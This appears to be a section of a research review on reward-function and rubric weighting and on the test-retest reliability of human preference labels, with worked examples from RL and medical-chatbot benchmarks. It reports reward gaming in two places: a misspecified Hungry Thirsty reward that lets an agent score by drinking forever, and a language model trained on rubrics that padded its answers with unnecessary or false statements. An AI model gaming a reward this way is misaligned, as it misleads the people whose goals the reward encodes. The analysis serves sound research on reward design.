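The driving audit relied on common sense to infer what designers wanted. Booth and colleagues instead gave people a task with an explicit goal. In a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. The goal is to be free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible.

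The reward function consists of only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A simple correct version gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward.

The 30 participants counted as experts because they had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus of $10 for the ten best agents. Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the behavior that earned the most reward was not the best behavior for the task. When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were at opposite corners.

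The table shows one of the rewards that failed.

| State of the agent | Correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant's numbers are sensible as grades for how well the agent is doing at a given moment. But training maximizes their sum over 200 steps, and the best way to do that is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 on most steps. If it sets out for food nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids, it will arrive without getting thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Each step it spends hungry and thirsty on the way earns 1.3 points less than a step at the water.

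The participant had graded how promising each state was. Being free of thirst matters only because the agent can then eat. Training already counts that benefit when it adds up later rewards, so giving extra points for being free of thirst counts it twice. In the regret model discussed earlier, these grades are closer to V, the reward still to come, than to the reward itself.

Of the 30 participants, 25 (83%) graded states this way at some point, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this grading the main cause of the failures, though at least nine of the 25 still submitted a valid reward. One participant recognized the problem, warning that an agent might collect points at the water instead of looking for food, yet still submitted a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty.

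### Weights that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works well with one algorithm may work badly with another. They trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and trained new agents, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the first (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Agents trained on one of the rewards went without hunger about seven times as long at 0.8 as at 0.99.

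Booth and colleagues say that a designer has "overfit" a reward if it suits the designer's own algorithm or settings but does worse than an alternative elsewhere. In their user study, 22 people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, and 15 of them (68%) had overfit by the study's test. A reward counted as overfit if any reward that the same person had discarded did better with any of three standard algorithms, by a margin of 20,000 steps without hunger. The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because that margin is only 2% of the million steps in a training run and each person's set of rewards had several chances to reach it.

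Some cases were drastic, however. With one of the algorithms, a reward function that one participant discarded gave about 138,000 steps without hunger, while the one they submitted gave about 1,000. The submitted function may have suited the participant's own settings, which this test didn't use. But a number that is supposed to express how much a meal is worth shouldn't depend on the learning algorithm.

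### The case for tuning

Tuning a reward can still be justified, because people often discover what they want by seeing what they get. For example, a designer may not think about whether passengers feel safe until the trained car brakes late at every junction. Knox and colleagues accept revising a reward to reflect a better understanding of the goal, but they object to changing the statement of the goal to help a particular algorithm learn faster.

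The other defense is that large penalties can stop a system from learning. Suppose a system that is still learning completes half of its 10 km trips and crashes on the rest. With a crash penalty of 5 points, it earns an average of 2.5 points per trip, so it keeps driving and can improve. With the penalty of 99,995, it loses an average of almost 50,000 points per trip and correctly learns to stay parked. A designer who wants the car to drive at all may therefore have to choose a penalty too small to defend as a judgment about safety.

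Knox and colleagues reply that the low penalty can be temporary. The designer first writes down the true penalty, then trains with a much smaller one and raises it to the true value as the car improves. Training can also start from a car that already drives reasonably well. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn.

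This seems right in principle, but neither team showed that it works for driving, and Knox and colleagues list such a demonstration as future work. Even so, if the true reward is written down separately, a safety engineer could look at the 99,995 and ask whether one collision per 100,000 km is acceptable. The engineer couldn't check a value of 5 this way if the designer chose it to get the car moving.

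### Checking weights against a person's preferences

More recent work offers designers a way to check their weights without training anything. The trajectory alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues compares how a reward function and a person rank the same examples of behavior. If there are no ties,

coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the paper's example, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise earns 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the reward orders the other five correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

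Without the risky car, only the three certain outcomes remain, and the coefficient is a perfect 1. It would still be 1 if the crash penalty were changed to 1 point or 100,000. The coefficient uses only the order of the outcomes, so it can reveal a wrong magnitude only if the examples include gambles or trade-offs whose ranking depends on that magnitude.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Without help they chose correctly 65% of the time, and six of them did no better than chance. When they could see the coefficients, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The test favors the coefficients because the researchers calculated the "expert" ranking from the true goal, whereas a real expert would make mistakes. The study also didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce the ranking.

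The later study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* was more demanding. The practitioners had to set all eight weights for the lunar lander, and the reference preferences came from a person who had compared pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the rewards of the six people who saw the coefficient touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. The second group's average had a standard error of 0.20, which is only possible with five people if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The difference between the groups therefore depends on very few people. Even so, four out of five practitioners with advanced degrees produced weights that failed. The people without the coefficient had changed their weights about 50 times on average, and those with it about 44 times.

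### Rewards drafted by language models

Language models can now tune reward functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 read a simulator's code, wrote several reward functions, and refined the most promising ones after seeing the training results. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, but it needed many full training runs. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a smaller version of this loop, in which GPT-6 Astra compares two candidate rewards and then writes two more.

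Using a language model to design the reward function is still trial and error, only faster, so the final weights still depend on what happened to train well. The process also needs a separate score to judge the trained agents. Eureka's original experiments used scores that came with the environments, but in the 2026 version the language model also builds the evaluator, so the definition of success comes from the model too.

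*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested whether a language model can translate a person's goals into reward weights. The model, Gemini 3, wrote weights for simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic, and the results were scored with the trajectory alignment coefficient. For an insulin objective that put health risks first, the model scored 0.16 when given only the task and 0.21 when also given an extremely detailed description of the objective, which another language model had written after reading the code of the true reward. With three runs each, that difference is well within the noise. Descriptions helped much more for some other objectives, and one traffic reward reached a perfect 1.00.

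Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method infers the weights from comparisons. Language models first choose a few features, such as the number of critically ill people and the strictness of a lockdown. The method then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, asks which outcome is better, and calculates weights that fit the answers. When a language model answered the questions from the same detailed description, the insulin score rose from 0.21 to 0.84. For one traffic objective, however, the method did worse than asking for a reward directly. Still, the insulin result suggests that concrete comparisons can elicit weights that a direct request doesn't. The researchers have not yet tried the method with human labelers, who might struggle to compare outcomes that could never happen.

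### Treating the numbers as evidence

An older line of research assumes that designers' numbers will be wrong and tries to infer what the designers meant. Suppose a designer has tested a household robot only in rooms without a vase. The weight the designer gave to breaking vases had no effect on the robot's behavior there, so it is weak evidence of how much the designer cares about vases. The weights that did affect behavior are better evidence, because the designer saw their results and was satisfied.

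Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, express this as a probability. If w is the stated reward and w* the true one, then

P(w | w*, environment) ∝ exp(β · R),

where R is the true reward of the behavior that w produces in that environment, and β is larger for more careful designers. The formula makes a designer more likely to state weights that lead to good behavior in the environment at hand. Bayes' rule then turns this around, from the stated weights to the probable true ones.

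Ratner and colleagues use the formula to let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, without worrying whether it works in the others. The program then infers a common reward from all of them. They compared this with the usual method of finding one reward for all environments at once. In one study, 30 online participants set weights with sliders for five grid worlds. In another, 60 participants did so for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. On average, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Follow-up experiments found smaller gains, and almost none when every environment contained all the relevant features, because the designer then has to solve the whole problem each time.

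The researchers simplified the task by showing participants the desired behavior, so participants didn't have to decide trade-offs such as how close a robot arm should come to someone's head to spare a vase. The studies show that people can turn a known behavior into weights more easily when they work on one environment at a time.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let designers choose the behavior themselves. Their program keeps a range of possible true rewards that fit what the designer has written so far. It proposes a new test environment that should narrow the range as much as possible, and the designer revises the reward to work there too. Some of these environments didn't look difficult. In one, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

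Fourteen robotics experts tried the program on a driving task, revising their rewards over four rounds. The rewards they wrote with it led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than those they wrote using random environments or the most crowded ones. All 14 experts came from the researchers' institution, and the list of violations covers only some of what makes driving bad. Still, the program improves on ordinary trial and error, in which designers find failures by luck or after deployment.

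### Whether designers would choose the same numbers again

None of these studies measured whether a designer would choose the same numbers a second time. Knox and colleagues examined one published reward per paper, and Booth and colleagues saw each participant for a single hour. There are hints that some weights would change. For example, one of Booth's participants, after choosing three of the four numbers, said of the last, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." But such hints don't show how much a designer's weights would vary, or whether the important ones would vary less.

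A repeat test would have to compare what the weights imply, because different numbers can express the same values. If in March a designer gives 10 points for a trip and −5 for a crash, and in June gives 100 and −50, both sets of weights imply that one collision per 10 km is acceptable. If the June figures were instead 10 and −50, the acceptable rate would be one per 55 km, and the designer's tolerance for crashes would have fallen by a factor of more than five.

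## Audits of the points experts assign in rubrics

Experts who write rubrics choose far more numbers than the handful a designer chooses for a driving reward, and unlike that designer, they often don't see how a system trained on their numbers behaves. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points.

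A language model acts as the judge and decides, one criterion at a time, whether a response fits the description. Negative criteria describe faults. The score is

score = (points of all criteria that the response fits) / (sum of the positive points in the rubric).

Here is an invented rubric for a user who reports chest pain, with two responses.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
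| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes | No |
| Asks about other symptoms | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains the possible causes | +4 | No | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin without asking about allergies | −6 | Yes | No |

The positive points add up to 22. Response A gets 10 + 3 − 6 = 7 points, so its score is 7/22, or 0.32. Response B gets 5 + 3 = 8 points and scores 0.36, so it wins even though it doesn't mention an ambulance. If the physician had given the aspirin criterion −4 instead of −6, Response A would have scored 9/22, or 0.41, and won.

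Dividing by 22 affects trade-offs between questions, though not which of these two responses scores higher. Ten points are worth 0.45 in this rubric but would be worth 0.10 in one with 100 positive points. So even if physicians meant ten points to represent the same value in every rubric, the scores would not meet Whitfill and Slocum's condition for comparing models.

### Where the points come from

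*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied the HealthBench formula to law and finance. Its 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. For each criterion, the expert chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that level. A critically important criterion gets 8 to 10 points, an important one 4 to 7 and a slightly important one 1 to 3. The negative levels mirror these. The levels are supposed to make the weights less noisy. But they wouldn't settle the chest-pain example, because −6 and −4 belong to the same level.

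The paper reports that independent experts agreed with the criteria 93.9% of the time. They judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, but the paper doesn't list the points among the things they checked. An expert could approve of a criterion's text and still think it deserves one point instead of three, so the 93.9% is evidence about what the rubrics contain but not about the weights. Experts also disagreed somewhat about whether responses met the criteria. When two experts graded the same responses, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

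Akyürek and colleagues also note that scores depend on how an expert phrases a criterion. If the physician replaced the aspirin penalty with 6 points for avoiding that mistake, the positive total would rise to 28, and the two responses would score 0.46 and 0.50 instead of 0.32 and 0.36, even though nobody's values had changed. Their alternative formula, which measures each score from the lowest possible score, gives 0.46 and 0.50 under both wordings.

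*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that people weighted HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale" for putting one above another. In the paper's own test, on lung cancer, an automated system derives the criteria from a clinical guideline and the research behind it, then sorts them into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have tiers, each with its own weight. A reader can then trace why a criterion is in its tier. But a guideline can't show how many nice-to-have details would make up for a missing must-have, so someone still has to choose the weights.

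Chen and colleagues give a response zero if it makes one of the worst errors, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, whatever else it contains. If careless advice about aspirin counted as such an error, Response A would score zero whether the penalty was −6 or −4. The expert would only have to decide which errors warrant a zero.

### Comparing the points with other judgments

One way to test the weights is to ask other people which criteria are essential. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a measure for this in 1975, the content validity ratio. If n of the N members of a panel call a criterion essential, then

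content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the criterion essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. Four votes out of five give a ratio of (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, calculated this ratio for every criterion in 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional tasks and half for command-line work. They checked whether criteria with more points also had higher ratios. In 12 rubrics, all the criteria had the same ratio, so there was no order to compare. In the other 48, the rank correlation between points and ratio averaged only 0.195, and in ten of them it was negative, meaning the less essential criteria tended to carry more points.

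The panel's five members were characters played by the language model GPT-5.5, including a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task on emergency heart care. The correlations therefore show that the experts' points often disagree with one model's votes, but not which is wrong. The same result from a panel of real experts would count heavily against the points. Five yes-or-no votes also allow only six different ratios, which produces many ties. And because the test uses only the order of the weights, it can't distinguish weights of 10, 9 and 8 from weights of 10, 2 and 1.

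Aich and colleagues also calculated how much of the full score a response could keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting every other criterion. In the worst case, it kept 95% on average. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the worst case is always the essential criterion with the fewest points. In a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, failing any one of them leaves 95%.

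Another of their experiments helps explain why ordinary reviews miss bad weights. They moved points from essential to inessential criteria in 35 rubrics without changing the wording of the criteria. Sixteen of the 17 measures they had been using to detect damaged rubrics did not detect the change. A reviewer who checks only whether each criterion is accurate and relevant would miss it too.

In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100 percentage points among the criteria for each of five parts of a thesis. They compared the average weights with those in RubiSCoT, an AI grading system whose developers had relied on their own judgment. The two sets differed by an average of 4.3 points per criterion. With 35 criteria across the five parts, a typical criterion was worth only about 14 points. The largest gap was for how well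 the introduction positions the thesis within its field, which the developers gave 16 points more than the supervisors did.

Averages can hide disagreement among the supervisors. If half of them gave a criterion 0 points and the other half gave it 30, the average would be 15, which nobody chose. The published comparison is between averages, so it doesn't show how much individual supervisors' weights differed.

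When the researchers put the supervisors' weights into the grading system, its scores came only slightly closer to those of human graders. Across 80 theses, the average difference was originally 11.18%. It was 11.16% with the supervisors' average weights and 10.85% with separate weights for four kinds of degree, an improvement well within chance. Two people grading the same thesis differed by only 4.44%, so most of the system's disagreement with people must have had other causes. Gursahaney and colleagues raise the possibility that the system's scores on different criteria were too similar for the weights to matter, since a thesis that gets 80 on every criterion gets 80 overall under any weights.

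### Expert weights against equal ones

If the weights matter so little, a developer could save the experts time by weighting every criterion equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in 1979, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Adding up several measures with equal weights often predicts an outcome, such as students' later grades, nearly as well as using statistically fitted weights. The measures must be on a common scale, and one must know whether a higher score on each predicts a higher or lower outcome. On this view, experts are useful mainly for knowing what to measure.

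Simple arithmetic shows why this can work. If K criteria vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between a total with weights w₁, …, w_K and a total with equal weights is

r = (w₁ + … + w_K) / √(K · (w₁² + … + w_K²)).

The physician assigned 10, 5, 4 and 3 points to the four positive criteria in the chest-pain rubric, so this is 22 / √(4 · 150), or 0.90. Those points would rank most responses in much the same order as equal weights would.

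But even when the correlation is high, equal weights can reverse the ranking in the cases the physician cared about. Suppose one response only tells the user to call an ambulance, in technical language, and another only explains the possible causes, in plain language. The first wins by 10 points to 7 with the physician's weights but loses by 1 to 2 with equal weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give a similar example in which a response that names the wrong capital of France beats one that says Paris, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing.

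Such cases matter more in training than they did for Dawes, because training changes the responses in whatever way raises the score, while predicting grades doesn't change the students. A mistake in the weights that affects few responses at the start can therefore affect many by the end.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, compared equal weights with the official weights of the PointRubric benchmark, which gives 3 points to hard requirements and 1 to soft ones. They tested ten settings, using two judge models and five ways of combining the judges' scores. In each, they measured how often a whole group of responses was ranked in exactly the right order. The official weights lowered this figure in four settings, left it unchanged in two and raised it in four. The changes ranged from −0.96 to +1.73 percentage points and averaged about +0.14.

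The "right order" in this experiment was the order of the official total scores, which used the same 3s and 1s. The official weights were therefore correct by definition, and a judge that made no mistakes would have reproduced the order with them. They still didn't reliably help, which suggests that errors and quirks in the judges' scoring canceled out their advantage. The result doesn't show that the official weights misjudge what is important.

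Fan and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the weights, and it beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings. The network could learn which criteria a judge scores accurately, so its weights don't necessarily reflect how important the criteria are. They may suit that particular judge, just as some hand-written rewards suit a particular learning algorithm.

The experiments of Yang and colleagues give stronger evidence for unequal weights, though a language model set the weights there. GPT-4.1 compares the criteria two at a time and decides which matters more for the user's request. It judges each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The researchers assume that the more important criterion in a pair should have α times the weight of the other. They put these ratios in a table and use its principal eigenvector as the weights, a method from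 the 1970s. If the answers contradict each other too much, the model compares the pairs again.

The table shows how often the response that people or the benchmark preferred also got the higher score.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | GPT-4.1 states weights directly | GPT-4.1 compares pairs of criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
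| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Weights the model stated directly were hardly better than equal weights, while the pairwise method gained 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers chose α and one other setting separately for each benchmark, which may have slightly inflated the method's results.

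In this method, the model only ranks the criteria, and the researchers set how much their weights differ by choosing α. Suppose the model ranks the ambulance first, asking about symptoms second and plain language third. With α = 2 the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and with α = 4 they are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. Yet accuracy was about the same for every α of 2 or more that the researchers tried. On these benchmarks, ranking the criteria apparently helped, but knowing how much more important one was than another added little.

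That isn't direct evidence about the points physicians or lawyers assign, because the researchers removed any weights that came with the rubrics. Neither study includes a fair test of expert points, which would compare them with equal weights on responses that other experts had ranked without seeing the points.

### Why ten points may not count for ten

Even if an expert's weights are exactly right, a criterion can have more or less influence than its points suggest. One reason is the judge. Many judges give a score between 0 and 1 for their confidence that a response meets a criterion, instead of a plain yes or no. Fan and colleagues show that the influence of a criterion is then

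effective weight = stated weight × (average score when met − average score when not met).

Suppose a judge gives a hard requirement an average score of 0.9 when a response meets it and 0.7 when it doesn't. If its stated weight is 3, its effective weight is that weight times the 0.2 gap between the averages, or 0.6. A soft requirement with a weight of 1 and averages of 0.9 and 0.1 has an effective weight of 0.8, so it counts for more. Such differences between gaps are common. For one small judge model, the gap was 0.71 for a typical criterion, with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

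When Fan and colleagues rescaled that judge's raw scores so that every criterion had the same gap, the share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75% to 70%, even though they used the true answers to do the rescaling. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Limiting extremely high and low scores raised the share from 75% to 77%.

The responses matter as well as the judge. If every response tells the user to call an ambulance, those ten points have no effect on which response wins, and the three points for plain language may decide it. (Swing weighting, a method from decision analysis, ties each weight to a stated range of outcomes for this reason.)

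Overlap has the opposite effect and gives one quality too much influence. If three criteria worth 4 points each all reward a clear recommendation, that recommendation earns 12 points, more than the ambulance. An expert can easily miss this because each weight looks reasonable and the total of 12 doesn't appear in the rubric. Yang and colleagues describe a question about longer opening hours where a bare recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria and beats a response that explains the benefits and drawbacks. PRBench tells its experts not to repeat criteria. A method that reduces the weights of correlated criteria, without considering their importance, beat equal weights on all six benchmarks in the table.

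Rubrics can also penalize too little to prevent padding. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical rubrics from a public collection in which about 90% of criteria reward something for being present and only 9% concern something that should be absent. The trained model satisfied more criteria, but its answers became longer and contained more unnecessary or false statements. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without the rubric, it chose the trained model's over the original model's only 10.6% of the time. This rose to 68.0% when the training reward also depended on the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct. Language models had written these rubrics, but an expert's rubric with few penalties would create the same incentive.

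If the chest-pain rubric also deducted 3 points for irrelevant material, a response that rambled until it had asked about other symptoms and listed some causes would gain 9 points and lose 3. Three points may be a fair deduction for one irrelevant sentence, but a yes-or-no criterion applies only once, so ten irrelevant paragraphs would lose the same 3 points. The penalty would have to exceed 9 points for this rambling to lower the score, and that is far too much for one irrelevant sentence. Counting the irrelevant sentences, as Ryu and colleagues in effect do, avoids the problem.

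### Questions for the experts

Response B scores higher than Response A on the physician's chest-pain rubric. An auditor could easily show the physician both responses and ask which is better. If the physician picks A, at least one of the weights is wrong or the rubric lacks a criterion. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which checks hand-written rewards against a person's ranking, could summarize many such answers. The audits above compare experts' points with a model's votes or with other people's averages, but omit this simpler check of whether experts accept the trade-offs in their own rubrics.

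These audits also don't show whether experts would assign the same points a month later. The thesis supervisors filled in one survey, in March 2026, and the reviewers in PRBench judged the existing criteria without assigning points of their own. A physician might reliably call the aspirin mistake "detrimental" but give it −6 one time and −4 another, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two responses.

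A repeat test should therefore hide the original points from the expert, then measure both the correlation between the old and new points and the number of response pairs whose order changes. In the chest-pain rubric, equal weights had a correlation of 0.90 with the physician's weights but still ranked explaining the causes above calling an ambulance. An expert's second set of points could likewise have a correlation of 0.90 with the first and still reverse the order of two responses.

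## Studies that ask people the same question again

A retest needs only a few questions that a person has already answered. The organizer hides the earlier answers, waits, and asks again, ideally with the left and right responses swapped.

The hard part is deciding how long to wait before asking again. After ten minutes, a labeler may remember their earlier answer, which inflates the retest score. After a year, they may have changed their mind for good reasons.

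Cost is a smaller obstacle. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per labeler, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but too few to measure consistency precisely. With 20 repeats, a labeler who gives the same answer 85% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 70% to 100%.

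### Measuring consistency

When the question is a choice between options, the simplest measure of consistency is the share of repeated questions on which the answer changed. Someone who picks at random between two options will change their answer half the time on average, so the worst rate to expect is 50% rather than 100%.

For ratings, researchers often report the mean absolute change, which is the average distance between the two answers. They also report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares real differences between items with everything that makes the answers unstable:

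ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(sessions) + V(noise)).

Each V is a variance, the average squared distance from a mean. V(items) measures how much the labeler's typical ratings differ between items, V(sessions) measures how much the ratings shift overall between sessions, and V(noise) measures the remaining variation. If these are 300, 0 and 200, the ICC is 300/500, or 0.6. With the same noise but items so similar that V(items) is only 50, the ICC would be 50/250, or 0.2. A researcher can therefore raise the ICC by including some very good and very bad responses, which makes coefficients from different studies hard to compare.

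In this invented example, a labeler rates three responses to one prompt at 20, 40 and 60 on Monday. The table shows three possible retests on Friday.

| Friday's ratings | What happened | Correlation | ICC | Mean absolute change | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 80 | Every rating rose by 20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 20 | 40 |
| 0, 40, 80 | Every gap doubled | 1.00 | 0.86 | 13.3 | 80 |
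| 30, 30, 70 | Ratings wobbled | 0.87 | 0.89 | 10 | 40 |

The general rise has the worst ICC and the largest mean change, but it does no harm if the labeler rates all the responses to a prompt in one session, because the added constant cancels out. The doubled gaps are a serious problem because a medical prompt that the labeler happened to rate on Friday would count twice as much as one from Monday, and the correlation would not show this. A retest of value magnitudes should therefore compare the gaps as well as the ratings.

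Gaps are also harder to repeat than ratings, since each gap contains the noise of two ratings. If single ratings have a reliability of R, and the ratings of paired responses have a correlation of c, the reliability of the gap is

(R − c) / (1 − c).

Ratings of paired responses are often correlated, for example because a labeler likes some topics and rates every response about them highly. If each rating has a reliability of 0.6 and the correlation between the two ratings is 0.4, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.33.

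### What averaging can fix

Averaging several judgments reduces the noise. In the example with variances of 300 and 200, the average of three independent judgments has a noise variance of 200/3, or about 67, so its reliability is 300/367, or about 0.82. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any number of judgments k:

R_k = k · R / (1 + (k − 1) · R) = 3 · 0.6 / (1 + 2 · 0.6) ≈ 0.82.

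The same formula applies when the judgments come from different people. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.241 for a single rater's preferences among text responses and 0.738 for the average of about nine raters, close to the 0.74 that the formula predicts.

However, averaging doesn't remove a bias present in every rating. If a labeler always gives long responses ten extra points, the average of three ratings is still ten points too high. The bias can also raise the retest score. Suppose it adds 100 to the variance between items, because some responses are long and others short. The ICC then rises from 0.60 (300/500) to 0.67 (400/600), although the ratings are less accurate.

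### Who should get the kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated the same questions unusually often. They asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order.

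In the easy repeated pairs, more than 99% of all answers favored the same patient. In one of the difficult pairs, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and Patient B 20. Patient A also had more elderly dependents and a healthier weight, but Patient B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Participants chose Patient A 63% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of answers that matched the person's more frequent choice. Stability averaged about 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 90% on the four pairs that divided participants most. On those four pairs, then, 10 to 14% of answers went against the person's usual choice, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%. Many people dropped out, so these results come from 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second. Only five of the 52 never changed their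 answer on any of the six pairs.

An instability of 14% sounds better than it is, because the worst possible score is close to 50%. Even a person who tossed a coin 20 times would on average get the more frequent side 59% of the time. The figure also isn't the chance that two answers differ. If m is the average stability, s is its standard deviation across people, and each person's answers are independent, that chance is

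2 · (m · (1 − m) − s²).

For the pair described above, m was 0.858 and s was 0.141, so a researcher who asked the same people only twice would expect about 20% of answers to change.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features per patient. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. Their average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs of patients and was higher for pairs that involved more trade-offs.

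Both studies ask for choices, but the researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature. These weights are value magnitudes, since they imply how many years of life make up for one dependent. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each session and checked how often two sets predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two sessions of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs, while two different people agreed on 77.7%. This five-point gap understates the difference, because the researchers compared different people using weights fitted to all of each person's sessions, which are more precise. An imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule would have agreed with themselves on only 89.3% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to estimate the weights exactly. More than half of the apparent disagreement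 between a person's sessions could therefore be estimation error.

### Repeated labels for chatbot responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test that applies more directly to AI training. Participants compared two chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They could rate either response "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

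| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Total | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A change to "about the same" counted as a failure. In the full study 18% of judgments were ties, so someone who answered at random with that share of ties would match an earlier preference 41% of the time. Even the slight preferences were matched more often than that, so they contain some information.

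The difference of 15 percentage points between strong and slight preferences is plausible but uncertain, because the margin of error is about 22 points even if we treat all 75 comparisons as independent. The researchers still relied on this difference when they tested their reward models, keeping only the 291 of 673 pairs with clear preferences.

We can use these figures to estimate how much more a strong preference should count than a slight one. If a person chooses one response with probability q each time, two choices agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Ignoring ties, an agreement of 73.9% implies q = 0.85, and 58.6% implies q = 0.71. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these probabilities into score gaps of 1.7 and 0.9, so "much better" would be worth about twice as much as "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the true ratio could be quite different. The retest also counted a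 change from "much better" to "slightly better" as agreement, so it doesn't show whether people report the same strength of preference when asked again.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale, and each saw three of their pairs again later in the same session. For similarity of meaning, 19 of the 24 repeated ratings were identical, and the mean absolute change was 0.21 points. However, different people agreed less on this question than on any other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each person may have had a stable but personal idea of what counts as the same meaning. They may also have remembered their answers, since as few as 12 other pairs separated a repeat from the original.

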